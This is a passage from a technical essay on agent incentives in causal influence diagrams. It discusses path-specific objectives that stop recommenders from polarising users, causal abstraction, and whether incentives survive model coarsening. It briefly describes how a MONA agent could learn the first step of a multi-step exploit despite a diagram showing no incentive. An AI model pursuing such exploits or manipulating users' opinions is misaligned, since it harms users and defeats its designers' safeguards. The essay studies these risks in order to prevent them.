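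Taken literally, the rule excludes almost every learned reward function. Even the first-post predictor must learn how the model of a user's original opinions relates to clicks, and this relation can change with the mix of users or the accuracy of the model. These dependencies matter less for manipulation, because posts cannot affect original opinions. An analyst worried about manipulation should start with the rules that determine the variables downstream of the decision.

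The same check applies to the proof about later states in *MONA*. A MONA agent's reward for an action includes an overseer's approval of it. If developers fitted the approval function to how well similar actions had turned out many steps later, the function would depend on how those later states come about. The agent could then learn the first move of a multi-step exploit because such moves had turned out well in the data, although its diagram would still show no incentive on the later states.

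### Objectives that count only some paths

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Everitt and colleagues had in mind a particular kind of click predictor, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes in more detail. That paper's method divides the state of the environment into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical to rank them. A reward may also be hard to specify because the designers cannot describe what they want, the law forbids steering the variable (as with a market price), or the agent could tamper with the code that computes the reward.

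The agent should not use the delicate state as a means to its ends, though it may respond to that state. To achieve this, Farquhar and colleagues train the agent only on the effects of its actions along chosen paths. In their general diagram, they cut every arrow through which an action, directly or by way of the robust state, affects the delicate state. They prove that the resulting graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, and that the objective is, up to a constant,

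$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}$$

This is the utility of action $a$ if the delicate state developed as it would have under a default action $\bar{a}$. An ordinary objective would use $U_a$, in which the delicate state responds to $a$.

The formula explains why the three click predictors behave differently. The whole-series predictor estimates $U_a$, including the clicks gained by polarising users. The first-post predictor estimates clicks with opinions held at their original values. Farquhar and colleagues describe the proposal to freeze a model of the user's preferences as this kind of fixed-state intervention. The effect of freezing depends on which quantity the model estimates, since a frozen whole-series predictor would still reward polarisation.

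Scoring each post as if the user had seen no others ignores both the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions and any boredom from seeing similar posts. A path-specific objective could treat boredom as part of the robust state and count its effects, while excluding the effects of changed opinions.

### Choosing a baseline

The designer still has to decide what the delicate state would have been. Farquhar and colleagues offer three options:

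| Baseline | Assumed delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | what a trusted default policy would have led to | a simulation of the whole system |
| State | what a chosen rule for its natural development gives | knowledge of how it tends to change |
| Fixed state | its current value | a record of that value, and little expected change |

If the baseline depends on anything the action affects, the control incentive returns. The usual guarantees that training converges also hold only if the baseline does not depend on the policy being trained.

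The policy baseline shows that a system can violate the trust rule without steering its users. Suppose the default in the two-step example chooses each post by a coin flip. The user is then polarised at the second post with probability 1/2, so a neutral second post scores 0.4 clicks and a polarising one 0.6. The best series is a neutral post followed by a polarising one, with a score of 1.1. If posts did not change opinions, the best series would be two neutral posts. So the policy depends on how users react, through the reward function, and the path $\tilde{O} \to \tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$ is present. But the recommender gains nothing by changing opinions, because its score uses the opinions that the default would have produced. The word "only" in the trust rule is therefore too strong, and a violation is a reason to look at how the dependence arises.

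### What the experiments showed

In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective, which assumes that the person stays on the path, takes the long path unless the person ends up in the river anyway. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short path, so its average reward rose to 1.43. When they included a penalty of 11 for barging, which was not part of the agent's objective, it scored 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

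The second experiment used the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, in which population-based training had sped up the drift in users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and users' loyalty to the site as robust, reasoning that a site may try to earn loyalty through good service. They changed the score that decides which learners get copied, so that it used baseline interests instead of actual interests. Over 100 runs, all three baselines reduced the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as fast as before. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the learners more accurate.

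Users' interests still drifted under every method, and even when the recommender picked articles at random, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. The researchers call a state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and the simulated interests are not stable. Removing the control incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable. They think stability is hard to prove and that the degree of stability in any real system is an empirical question. A path-specific objective would still favour radicalising articles if those were the ones that most interested a user.

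The method was also easier to apply in the simulation than it would be with real users, because the researchers had written the rules by which interests change and could compute the baselines directly. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine the objective, so the designer needs further assumptions or a simulator. The designer also has to draw the causal graph, at least partly observe states such as beliefs, and decide which states count as delicate, which is an ethical choice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide reality into variables. If a designer classified opinion as delicate but left anger in the robust state, the objective would still reward making people angry.

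### Dependent mechanisms in later work

Kenton and colleagues suggested that mechanised graphs might extend incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms, but left this to future work. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done it. The game-theoretic version of mechanised graphs in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* allows arrows between rule nodes only if they lead into decision rules, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) follows the same convention. Neither can represent the arrow from users' reactions to the click predictor.

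In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. They define an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, where one change can replace the rules of several variables. An analyst could therefore treat a change in users' reactions and the refitting of the predictor as one change, but only if they already knew that the predictor depends on those reactions.

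At least one summary of the field also overlooks the objection. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists the work of Everitt and colleagues among proposals for designs that would prevent a recommender from polarising its users' politics. In the two-step example, only the first-post predictor, of the three, would prevent this.

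## Causal abstraction

Merging variables, omitting them and collapsing many rounds into one each needed its own rules, but the theory of causal abstraction applies a single test to all three. A coarse model correctly summarizes a detailed one if both predict the same effects of interventions. The theory covers ordinary causal models, which have no decision or utility nodes, so passing the test does not show whether incentives carry over.

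### Two routes to the same prediction

The basic definition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. It uses two maps. The map $\tau$ turns each state of the detailed model, meaning a value for every variable, into a state of the coarse model. The map $\omega$ turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. There are then two ways to predict, in coarse terms, what an intervention $i$ does. One can carry out $i$ in the detailed model and summarise the outcome with $\tau$, or translate $i$ with $\omega$ and carry out the result in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes lead to the same distribution:

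$$\tau\left(P_L^{do(i)}\right) = P_H^{do(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

$L$ stands for the detailed (low-level) model and $H$ for the coarse (high-level) one. The modeler chooses which interventions are allowed.

As a made-up example, let $X_1$ be 1 if a user reads an article and 0 otherwise, and let $X_2$ be 1 if the user gets into a quarrel and 0 otherwise. Each depends only on its own noise. The coarse model replaces them with the number of activities, $X = X_1 + X_2$, and keeps the outcome $Y$. The allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting both activities at once.

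| $X_1, X_2$ | $X$ | $Y = X_1 + X_2$ (hours on the site) | $Y = X_1 - X_2$ (satisfaction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The coarse model $Y = X$ is always right if the outcome is hours on the site. If the outcome is satisfaction, however, two interventions that both become "set $X$ to 1" produce outcomes of 1 and −1, and no function of $X$ can give both. Rubenstein and colleagues identify the same problem with total cholesterol, whose manipulations are ambiguous.

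Whether a summary is valid depends on which interventions we allow. Setting only $X_1$ to 1 leaves the number of activities at 1 or 2, depending on whether the user quarrels, so it does not correspond to setting $X$ to any value. Allowing this intervention would make even the valid summary fail. Conversely, if nobody quarrels and no allowed intervention starts a quarrel, then $X$, $X_1$ and satisfaction are always equal, and the invalid summary becomes valid until we add an intervention on quarrels. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their examples would also stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

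They also require $\omega$ to preserve order, so that an intervention that builds on another in the detailed model also builds on it in the coarse model. Suppose every user reads an article unless someone prevents it. Preventing quarrels sets the number of activities $X$ to 1, and then preventing reading as well sets it to 0. The second step adds to the first in the detailed model, but in the coarse model it replaces "set $X$ to 1" with "set $X$ to 0", so $\omega$ does not preserve order.

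Rubenstein and colleagues prove that removing a variable is exact if nothing depends on it or, in a model without cycles, if no allowed intervention sets it, provided that the simplified model may have dependent noise terms. They also prove a result about averages. Suppose the anger of $n$ users affects the hostility of $m$ comment threads linearly. Average anger is then a legitimate cause of average hostility if each user's anger adds the same total amount $a$ per unit to the threads, however it is spread among them. With two users and two threads, for example, each unit of one user's anger might add 3 to the first thread and 1 to the second, while each unit of the other's adds 2 to both. Raising average anger by 1 then raises average hostility by 4. In general the factor is $an/m$. (Rubenstein and colleagues print $a/m$, omitting the $n$.) The result extends the condition for cholesterol,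 that both components must have the same effect.

They also show that if a process is linear and stable, so that it settles down over time, and its noise stays constant, then a model of its final values is exact for interventions that hold a variable fixed throughout. This model can contain cycles even though the step-by-step model has none. A model in which a user's opinions and the posts they see cause each other can therefore be a correct summary, although it cannot serve as a causal influence diagram.

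### Stricter versions

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows with several examples that exact transformations can connect models that have little in common. One example can be adapted to a recommender. In the first model, inflammatory posts make users angry. In the second, posts and anger are independent. Suppose the only allowed interventions in the first model set the posts, and those in the second set posts and anger to the same value. If $\tau$ leaves every state unchanged and $\omega$ pairs "set the posts" with "set the posts and the anger", each model is an exact transformation of the other. A company could therefore present the second model as a correct summary of a system in which posts do make users angry. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar case, in which an exact transformation loses a causal relation, and warns that the connection between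 the two levels weakens as the allowed interventions become sparser.

Beckers and Halpern close these loopholes by tightening the definition in three places:

- The two routes must agree for every setting of the noise, which they call a context, and not only in distribution. Otherwise, if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and one context has probability 1, any two models can be exact transformations of each other.
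- Every coarse state must correspond to at least one detailed state.
- The modeler no longer chooses $\omega$ separately, because $\tau$ determines it. An intervention leaves some detailed states possible, and $\tau$ turns these into a set of coarse states. If this set contains exactly the coarse states in which certain variables have certain values, $\omega$ maps the intervention to setting those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no counterpart.

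They call the result a $\tau$-abstraction. With $M(u, i)$ for the outcome of intervention $i$ in context $u$, and $\tau_U$ for a map from detailed to coarse contexts, it requires

$$\tau(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(\tau_U(u), \omega_\tau(i))$$

for every context and every allowed intervention. In the recommender example, $\tau$ leaves every state unchanged, so "set the posts" has to translate into "set the posts", and the two models no longer match.

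*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) argues that part of this criticism doesn't apply to its framework. The framework treats the effects of interventions as basic instead of deriving them from equations, and requires them to match independently of the probabilities, so nobody can hide a mismatch by choosing a convenient distribution.

A strong $\tau$-abstraction also requires every intervention on the coarse model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a square image with 10,000 pixels, summarised by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves overlap, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. A modeler can set both numbers to compatible values but cannot set one and leave the other free. This requirement makes precise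 the rule that a modeler should be able to set each variable separately. A single variable that counts the black pixels in both halves combined meets the requirement.

Constructive abstraction, the strictest of their versions, also requires each coarse variable to summarise its own group of detailed variables, with no overlap between groups. The modeler drops any variables left over. Kinetic and potential energy fail this requirement as summaries of an object's velocity, height and mass, because both depend on mass. Merging variables, dividing their values less finely and dropping variables all fit this pattern, which makes constructive abstraction the natural version for someone simplifying a diagram. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that constructive abstraction also locates each coarse variable in the detailed model, whereas exactness guarantees only that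 the two models agree under corresponding interventions. With only an exact transformation, an analyst could know that "opinion" behaves as the coarse model predicts without knowing which of a user's traits it consists of.

### Summaries that are roughly right

Few coarse models are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the example of El Niño, a climate pattern that other researchers had recovered from detailed maps of wind speed and sea temperature in the Pacific. The coarse model was informative, but its predictions only approximated the outcomes. Beckers and colleagues measure the error of such a model by the largest distance between the two routes:

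$$d_\tau(M_L, M_H) = \min_{\tau_U} \max_{i,\,u} \; d\big(\tau(M_L(u,i)),\, M_H(\tau_U(u), \omega_\tau(i))\big)$$

Suppose a quarrel keeps a user on the site for 0.8 hours and an article for 1 hour. The coarse model $Y = 0.9X$ is off by 0.1 hours when the user quarrels or reads the article and correct otherwise, so its maximum error is 0.1 hours. If the model instead predicts satisfaction, which ranges from −1 to 1, any prediction at $X=1$ is off by at least 1 for one of the two activities.

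The modeler also has to choose the distance $d$. Beckers and colleagues leave this choice to the application, since a researcher who doesn't care about errors in one variable can give that variable no weight. The same coarse model can therefore be a good approximation for a company that tracks revenue and a bad one for a regulator worried about users' opinions.

The largest error can be too strict a standard. One could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no real heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention by its likelihood. Suppose that nine times out of ten, a user with one activity has read an article. A coarse model that predicts a satisfaction of 1 for $X=1$ then has an average error of 0.2 and a largest error of 2. The average is a reasonable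 measure when a heater or a doctor carries out the intervention. It is less reliable when an optimising system does, because the system will choose whichever activity serves its objective, and the old proportions no longer apply.

Errors can also grow when a modeler simplifies in several steps, depending on the order. Beckers and colleagues show that if the modeler summarises the detailed model exactly and then approximates the summary, the only error is that of the approximation. If the modeler approximates first and then summarises, the summary can magnify the error. For example, an error of one point on a thousand-point opinion scale is tiny, but if the summary records only "left" or "right", the same error can change a score near the middle from one to the other.

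Errors may also depend on the population. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) ranks abstractions by what they assume about the environment, meaning the distribution of the noise. A summary that an analyst has checked on one country's users may not hold in a country with a different mix of users.

### Grouping values that behave differently

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* brings several definitions of abstraction together in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, and distinguishes two justifications for treating different values of a variable as one. The usual one is that the values have the same effects, as reading and quarrelling do on hours spent on the site. The other is that their causes affect them in the same way, so that the mix of values within a group is always the same. Suppose that one in four users with a single activity has quarrelled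 and the rest have read, whatever posts a recommender shows. Their average satisfaction is then always $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The number of activities, $X$, is enough to predict how posts affect average satisfaction, but "set $X$ to 1" is still ambiguous because it could mean reading or quarrelling. An analyst can use such a variable to study the effects of posts but not to ask what would happen if someone controlled the variable directly.

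*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) deals with groups that fail the usual test because their members have different effects. In its example, insurance plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. A data scientist who records only "cheap" or "expensive" cannot determine the effect of a cheap plan, because it could be either plan 1 or plan 2. Xia and Bareinboim interpret "set the plan to cheap" as a distribution over the cheap plans, so fixing a value in the coarse model corresponds to a soft intervention in the detailed one.

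The more reputable company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, while the other company sells plan 1 to 10% and plan 2 to 40%. A cheap plan from the reputable company leads to a successful claim with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and one from the other company with probability 0.26. In the detailed model, the company affects claims only through the plan. The coarse model needs a direct arrow from company to claim, because its function for claims must account for which cheap plan each company tends to sell. Dividing a variable less finely can therefore add arrows to a graph, just as removing a whole variable can. The probabilities are correct only while the companies keep to their usual mix of plans.

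Soft interventions can also arise in the coarse model. If quarrels happen half the time, making a user read an article sets the number of activities to 1 or 2 with equal probability. A theory limited to fixed values has to forbid this intervention, but one that includes soft interventions can represent it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) includes interventions of this more general kind. Like *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, it uses category theory, but it defines abstraction for the questions a model is used to answer, such as "what happens to $Y$ if we set $X$?". An upward abstraction starts from a specific intervention on the detailed model and finds the corresponding coarse one. A downward abstraction starts from a coarse question and finds which detailed variables to set to answer it. An analyst with a list of feasible experiments needs the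 upward kind. The downward kind is for an analyst who has drawn a coarse diagram and wants to know what its nodes mean.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter version in which each mechanism of the coarse model, not just its overall predictions, must match a combination of mechanisms in the detailed model. They say that the definition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* amounts to this version after a necessary correction. The stricter version seems the right standard for mechanised causal graphs, in which experimenters change one variable's mechanism and hold the others fixed, because a change to a coarse mechanism then corresponds to a change in particular detailed mechanisms. Lorenz and Tull leave open how many ordinary abstractions meet this standard.

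### When any model fits any system

All these tests check a given map, so passing may mean nothing if the analyst can search freely for a map that passes. Researchers run into this problem when they study what algorithm a neural network has learned. They treat the network as the detailed model and a proposed algorithm as the coarse one. Single neurons rarely correspond to single concepts, so they first recode each layer's activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and then match parts of the recoded activations to the algorithm's variables.

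Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is trivial if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some such map matches the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can lead to every output. The first matters because activations that still identify the input contain, in coded form, every quantity that one could compute from the input, so a flexible enough map can find whichever quantity the algorithm requires.

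Their experiments measure how well a map works by swapping part of the recoded activations between two inputs and checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. With non-linear maps, networks with random weights scored above 80%. In another test, the algorithm identified which of two people in a sentence receives an action. It matched language models with random weights almost perfectly, and it also fitted small trained models that could not do the task. As training progressed, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map therefore seems to provide information that the score alone does not.

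One reply is to allow only simple maps. The theorem does not hold for linear maps, and many researchers believe that networks represent concepts linearly. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More expressive maps increase this risk, for example by making the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether its verb is singular or plural. The paper still recommends expressive maps where simple ones fail, and notes that finding an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is absent.

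Philosophers have long worried that on a loose enough definition, any physical system implements any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that they presumed causal and counterfactual requirements would prevent this. It classes the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument because the theorem holds with such requirements in place. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the alignment map is not unique even for a fixed pair of models.

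The theorem is less of a problem for causal influence diagrams, because analysts usually group posts, opinions and clicks without recoding them first. But the choice of detailed variables can already involve a recoding. For example, an analyst could describe a user by yesterday's and today's opinions, or by yesterday's opinion and the change since then, and abstraction theory cannot determine which description to start from. The analyst can at least fix $\tau$ and the allowed interventions before checking whether the models agree, because a match is informative only if it could have failed.

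### Choosing a scale by effective information

Consistency alone does not determine how much detail to keep. Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. Leaving a model unchanged always satisfies consistency, and Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that collapsing all its states into one does too.

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed choosing between descriptions of a system by comparing their effective information, which measures how much the system's current state determines its next one. According to *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026), the experimenter sets the current state at random, with equal probability for each state, and computes the mutual information between it and the next state. This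 is the quantity $I(C;E)$ that Kinney and Lombrozo use, with the current state as the cause, the next state as the effect and a uniform distribution over the interventions.

If a coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one, Hoel and his co-authors call this causal emergence.

Suppose a user is always in one of four moods. Three are pleasant, and from each of these the user is equally likely to move to any of the three. The fourth is anger, which never goes away. Grouping the pleasant moods gives a coarse model in which a user in a pleasant mood stays in one and an angry user stays angry.

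| Description | Effective information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Four moods | 0.81 |
| Pleasant or angry | 1 |
| A single state | 0 |

All three descriptions are consistent with the detailed dynamics, but the one with two states has the highest effective information, and most people would probably choose it too.

The gain from 0.81 to 1 bit, however, comes from how the experimenter sets the states. The user starts out angry a quarter of the time with four equally likely moods, and half the time with two equally likely states. If the experimenter keeps the same distribution over moods and only records them less finely, the coarse description also has 0.81 bits, so coarsening loses no information, as in Kinney and Lombrozo's measure, and gains none. The gain also depends on how finely the modeler first divided the states. If we split anger into three kinds, among which the user moves at random, the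 detailed description also has 1 bit, and the causal emergence disappears although the user behaves as before.

Liu and Zhang make the more general criticism that the verdict on emergence depends on the grouping and on the measure. Other researchers define emergence through different quantities, which can rank the same system differently. Even with a fixed measure, several groupings may tie for best, and they may not improve on the detailed description. In one example, grouping the vertices of a polygon improves one measure of symmetry and worsens another. Liu and Zhang think this dependence reflects the purpose of the research and leave each field to decide which properties matter.

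Effective information is also hard to compute when there are many states or the variables are continuous, because the experimenter has to know how the system behaves from every possible state. Yang and colleagues suggest learning the dynamics from data first, and test this on air pollution records.

They also use effective information to identify variables that act together, by subtracting the effective information of each variable alone from that of the whole group. They call the remainder synergy. For the two coins that were each useless to a guessing system, all of the information about whether they differ is synergy. High synergy is a reason to merge variables, or at least to examine them together.

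None of these quantities takes into account what a system is trying to achieve. Suppose advertisers pay more when the user is curious, which is one of the three pleasant moods. Effective information computed from the moods alone still favours the two-state model, which omits the distinction that a recommender would profit from. The consistency test rejects that model once the analyst adds revenue, because the pleasant moods no longer have the same effects.

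## Whether incentives survive abstraction

A coarse model can pass the tests for causal abstraction and still lead to the wrong conclusion about an incentive. The tests compare the outcomes of interventions, but an incentive also depends on which policy is best, and sometimes on what would have happened to the same user after a different decision.

A limited search found no published theorem on which incentives carry over from a detailed influence diagram to a coarser one. The closest result is a lemma by van Merwijk and colleagues about maps from the nodes of one influence diagram to the nodes of another. The maps must preserve node types, arrows and everything the decisions can observe. If an observation has positive value of information in a model of the first diagram, the node it maps to has positive value of information in the corresponding model of the second. Each node of the second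 diagram keeps all the values of the nodes that map to it, so the lemma covers merging, copying and deleting nodes, but not grouping a variable's values into coarser categories. The arguments below without a cited source are original and follow from the definitions, and their small models are made up.

### Seeing less

Let $X$ be uniform on the numbers 1 to 4. Action $a$ gives utility 1 if $X$ is at most 2, and action $b$ gives utility 1 otherwise. The table shows the utility a system can get if it sees $X$, or only which group $X$ belongs to.

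| What the system sees | Expected utility | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | – |
| $X$ itself | 1 | 0.5 |
| {1,2} or {3,4} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {1} or {2,3,4} | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| {1,3} or {2,4} | 0.5 | 0 |

The group is never worth more than $X$, because a system that sees $X$ can work out the group and follow any rule based on it. The group is worth as much as $X$ exactly when some optimal rule for a system that sees $X$ needs only the group. Wang (2026), in *Revelation Control*, a preprint on when short training trials are worth their cost, calls the inequality standard and proves the condition for any finite set of actions. For two actions, Wang also gives the exact loss. If $\Delta(x)$ is how much more $a$ pays than $b$ when $X=x$, then

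$$\text{loss} = \sum_{g} \min\Big( \sum_{x \in g} P(x)\,\Delta(x)^+,\; \sum_{x \in g} P(x)\,\Delta(x)^- \Big)$$

where $g$ ranges over the groups, $\Delta^+$ is the advantage of $a$ where it is better, and $\Delta^-$ is the advantage of $b$ where it is better. In the group {2,3,4}, $a$ is better by 1 for one number and $b$ for two. The smaller sum is 1/4, which is the loss of 0.25 in the table. The distinction between 1 and 2 never changes the better action, so a modeler can drop it at no cost, however much it helps to predict something else.

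If the group has value of information, $X$ has at least as much, but if the group has none, $X$ may still have some, so only a "yes" carries over to $X$. With merged nodes, only a "no" carries over, because if a merged node that keeps every value of its members has no value of information, none of its members do.

As with the two coins, groupings can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Learning whether $X$ is in {1,4} or {2,3} has no value on its own either, but a system that also learns whether $X$ is in {1,3} or {2,4} can identify $X$ and always win.

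Response incentives follow a similar pattern when $X$ is the only observation. If some optimal policy for a system that sees $X$ ignores it, a system that sees only the group can use the same policy, and it is optimal there too. A response incentive on the group therefore implies one on $X$. The reverse does not hold, because if the model records only whether $X$ is in {1,3} or {2,4}, every policy is optimal and nothing has a response incentive, although every optimal policy of a system that sees $X$ responds to it.

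All this assumes that the coarse model has the right numbers. An exact transformation, in which only the distributions have to match, is enough if it leaves the decision and the utility unchanged and its allowed interventions include every setting of the decision. What the system observes comes before the decision, so a policy $\pi$ that sees the coarse variable $\bar{X}$ has expected utility

$$E_\pi[U] = \sum_{\bar{x}} P(\bar{x})\, E[U \mid \bar{x},\, do(D=\pi(\bar{x}))]$$

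and the matching distributions determine every term.

Coarser decisions can cause the opposite error. Suppose there is a third action $c$ that always pays 1. Then $X$ has no value of information, since the system can choose $c$ without observing $X$. Now suppose a modeler merges $a$ and $c$ into one action and assumes that a system choosing it is equally likely to carry out either. The merged action pays 1 if $X$ is at most 2 and 0.5 on average otherwise. The system then appears to earn at most 0.75 on average without observing $X$ and 1 if it observes $X$, so $X$ appears to have a value of information of 0.25.

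### Setting a total

Value of control is what the system would gain if it could also choose how a variable behaves. For a coarse variable, it may be undefined. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, which the decision doesn't affect, and let the coarse variable be $T=A+B$ and utility be $U=A-B$. Average utility is 0, and setting $T$ to 0 or 2 also gives 0, but setting $T$ to 1 gives either 1 or −1, depending on which coin is 1.

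| How $T=1$ comes about | Utility at $T=1$ | Value of control of $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always $A=1$, $B=0$ | 1 | 1 |
| Either way, equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Always $A=0$, $B=1$ | −1 | 0 |

The second row follows Xia and Bareinboim, who interpret a coarse setting as a distribution over detailed ones. It suits a case where someone else sets the total without regard to the system's utility. The first row is better for a safety analysis, because a system that could set the total would presumably do so in the way that gives it the most utility. The first row also gives the same value as control over $A$ and $B$ together.

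The ambiguity disappears if all detailed settings in a group have the same effects, which Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. For example, if $U=A+B$, control of $T$ and control of the pair are both worth 1.

Even an unambiguous variable can lose value of control when the modeler coarsens one of its causes, because the system controls the variable by choosing a function of its causes. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin, $Z$ is uniform on $\{1,2,3,4\}$, and the graph has an arrow from $Z$ to $X$ that the current function for $X$ ignores. Utility doesn't depend on the system's decision. It is 1 if $X=1$ and $Z \le 2$, or if $X=0$ and $Z > 2$, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. A system that controls $X$ can set $X=1$ exactly when $Z \le 2$ and always get 1, so $X$ has a value of control of 0.5. If the modeler records only whether $Z$ is in $\{1,3\}$ or $\{2,4\}$, no function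 of that record does better than 0.5, and the value of control is zero.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) contrasts value of control with a narrower quantity, the value of Do, which counts only the gain from forcing a variable to one fixed value. The value of Do cannot exceed value of control. In the example, forcing $X$ to 1 gives 0.5 however finely the modeler records $Z$, so the value of Do is zero in both models. It doesn't depend on how $Z$ is divided, but it misses what the system could gain by controlling $X$.

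If the system observes $X$, the number of values $X$ has affects how much the system gains by controlling it. Suppose the system has to guess $Z$, which has four equally likely values and which it can't see, and $X$ is initially unrelated to $Z$. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If $X$ has four values, a system that controls it can make it copy $Z$ and always guess correctly, a gain of 0.75. If $X$ has two values, it can only indicate which half $Z$ is in, so the system guesses correctly half the time and gains 0.25. Grouping the values of $X$ doesn't violate abstract invariance here, since $X$ affects utility only through the system's own guess.

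### Grouping values by what they are worth

A modeler can let the utility determine the groups instead of choosing groups and then checking the incentives. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) proposes this as a correction to causal feature learning, a method by Chalupka and co-authors. The original method groups two values of a cause if setting either one gives the same distribution over effects. It groups two values of an effect if every setting of the cause makes them equally likely.

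Kinney and Watson's example concerns smoking and age at death. The table below shows their probabilities and the expected utility of each habit. They assign utilities ranging from −1000 for a non-smoker who dies before 50 to 2150 for a Marlboro smoker who lives past 90.

| Habit | Dies before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1772 |
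| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1729 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1947 |

The original method keeps the two kinds of smoker apart because their risks differ slightly. It also groups death before 50 with survival past 90, because the two are equally likely under each smoking habit. Kinney and Watson's version groups two values of the cause if both are optimal or both are not, and two values of the effect if they have the same utility whatever the cause. It separates smokers from non-smokers, and death before 50 from survival past 90.

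This method preserves the highest expected utility that a system could get by setting the cause. All values in the "optimal" group have the same expected utility, and although the other group is ambiguous, the system would never choose it. In the example with $U=A-B$, the method puts $A=1$, $B=0$ in one group and all other settings in the other. Controlling this two-valued variable is worth 1, the same as controlling $A$ and $B$ together.

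But the coarse cause records only whether a value is best. Someone who could not avoid smoking would prefer Marlboro by about 43 points, which the two-valued variable can't show. Instrumental control incentives depend on this kind of information too, because they concern what an alternative decision would have produced, and the alternative is usually worse.

Kinney and Watson also ran both methods on 10,000 simulated samples in which the cause takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2. The original method grouped −1 with 1, whose expected utilities are 4.50 and 7.50. Their method grouped −2 with 2, which both have an expected utility of 2.25. If the system set the original method's merged value and got −1 or 1 with equal probability, its expected utility would be 6.00, compared with 7.50 if it chose 1.

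The original method finds four patterns, including El Niño and La Niña, in weekly records of Pacific winds and sea temperatures. With a utility that strongly favours temperatures near 26°C, Kinney and Watson's method separates only an extreme form of the westerly wind associated with El Niño from everything else.

They anticipate the objection that such a method tells us about an arbitrary agent's interests instead of the system under study, and reply that scientific discovery always serves some goal. The objection has less force for a causal influence diagram, where the agent's interests are part of what the analyst wants to understand. But the analyst has to use the system's utility rather than their own, because grouping states by what the company cares about could remove a distinction that the recommender exploits.

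### What the other decision would have done

Instrumental control incentives are harder to preserve. Suppose an app shows one of two posts, $D=0$ or $D=1$. The user is in a good or a bad mood $W$, the app's greeting $X$ copies the mood, and the user clicks if the greeting fits, so $U=1$ if $X=W$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\varepsilon$ be a fair coin that stands for the user's natural mood. In the first model, posts have no effect on mood:

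$$W = \varepsilon, \quad X = W$$

In the second model, post 1 reverses the mood:

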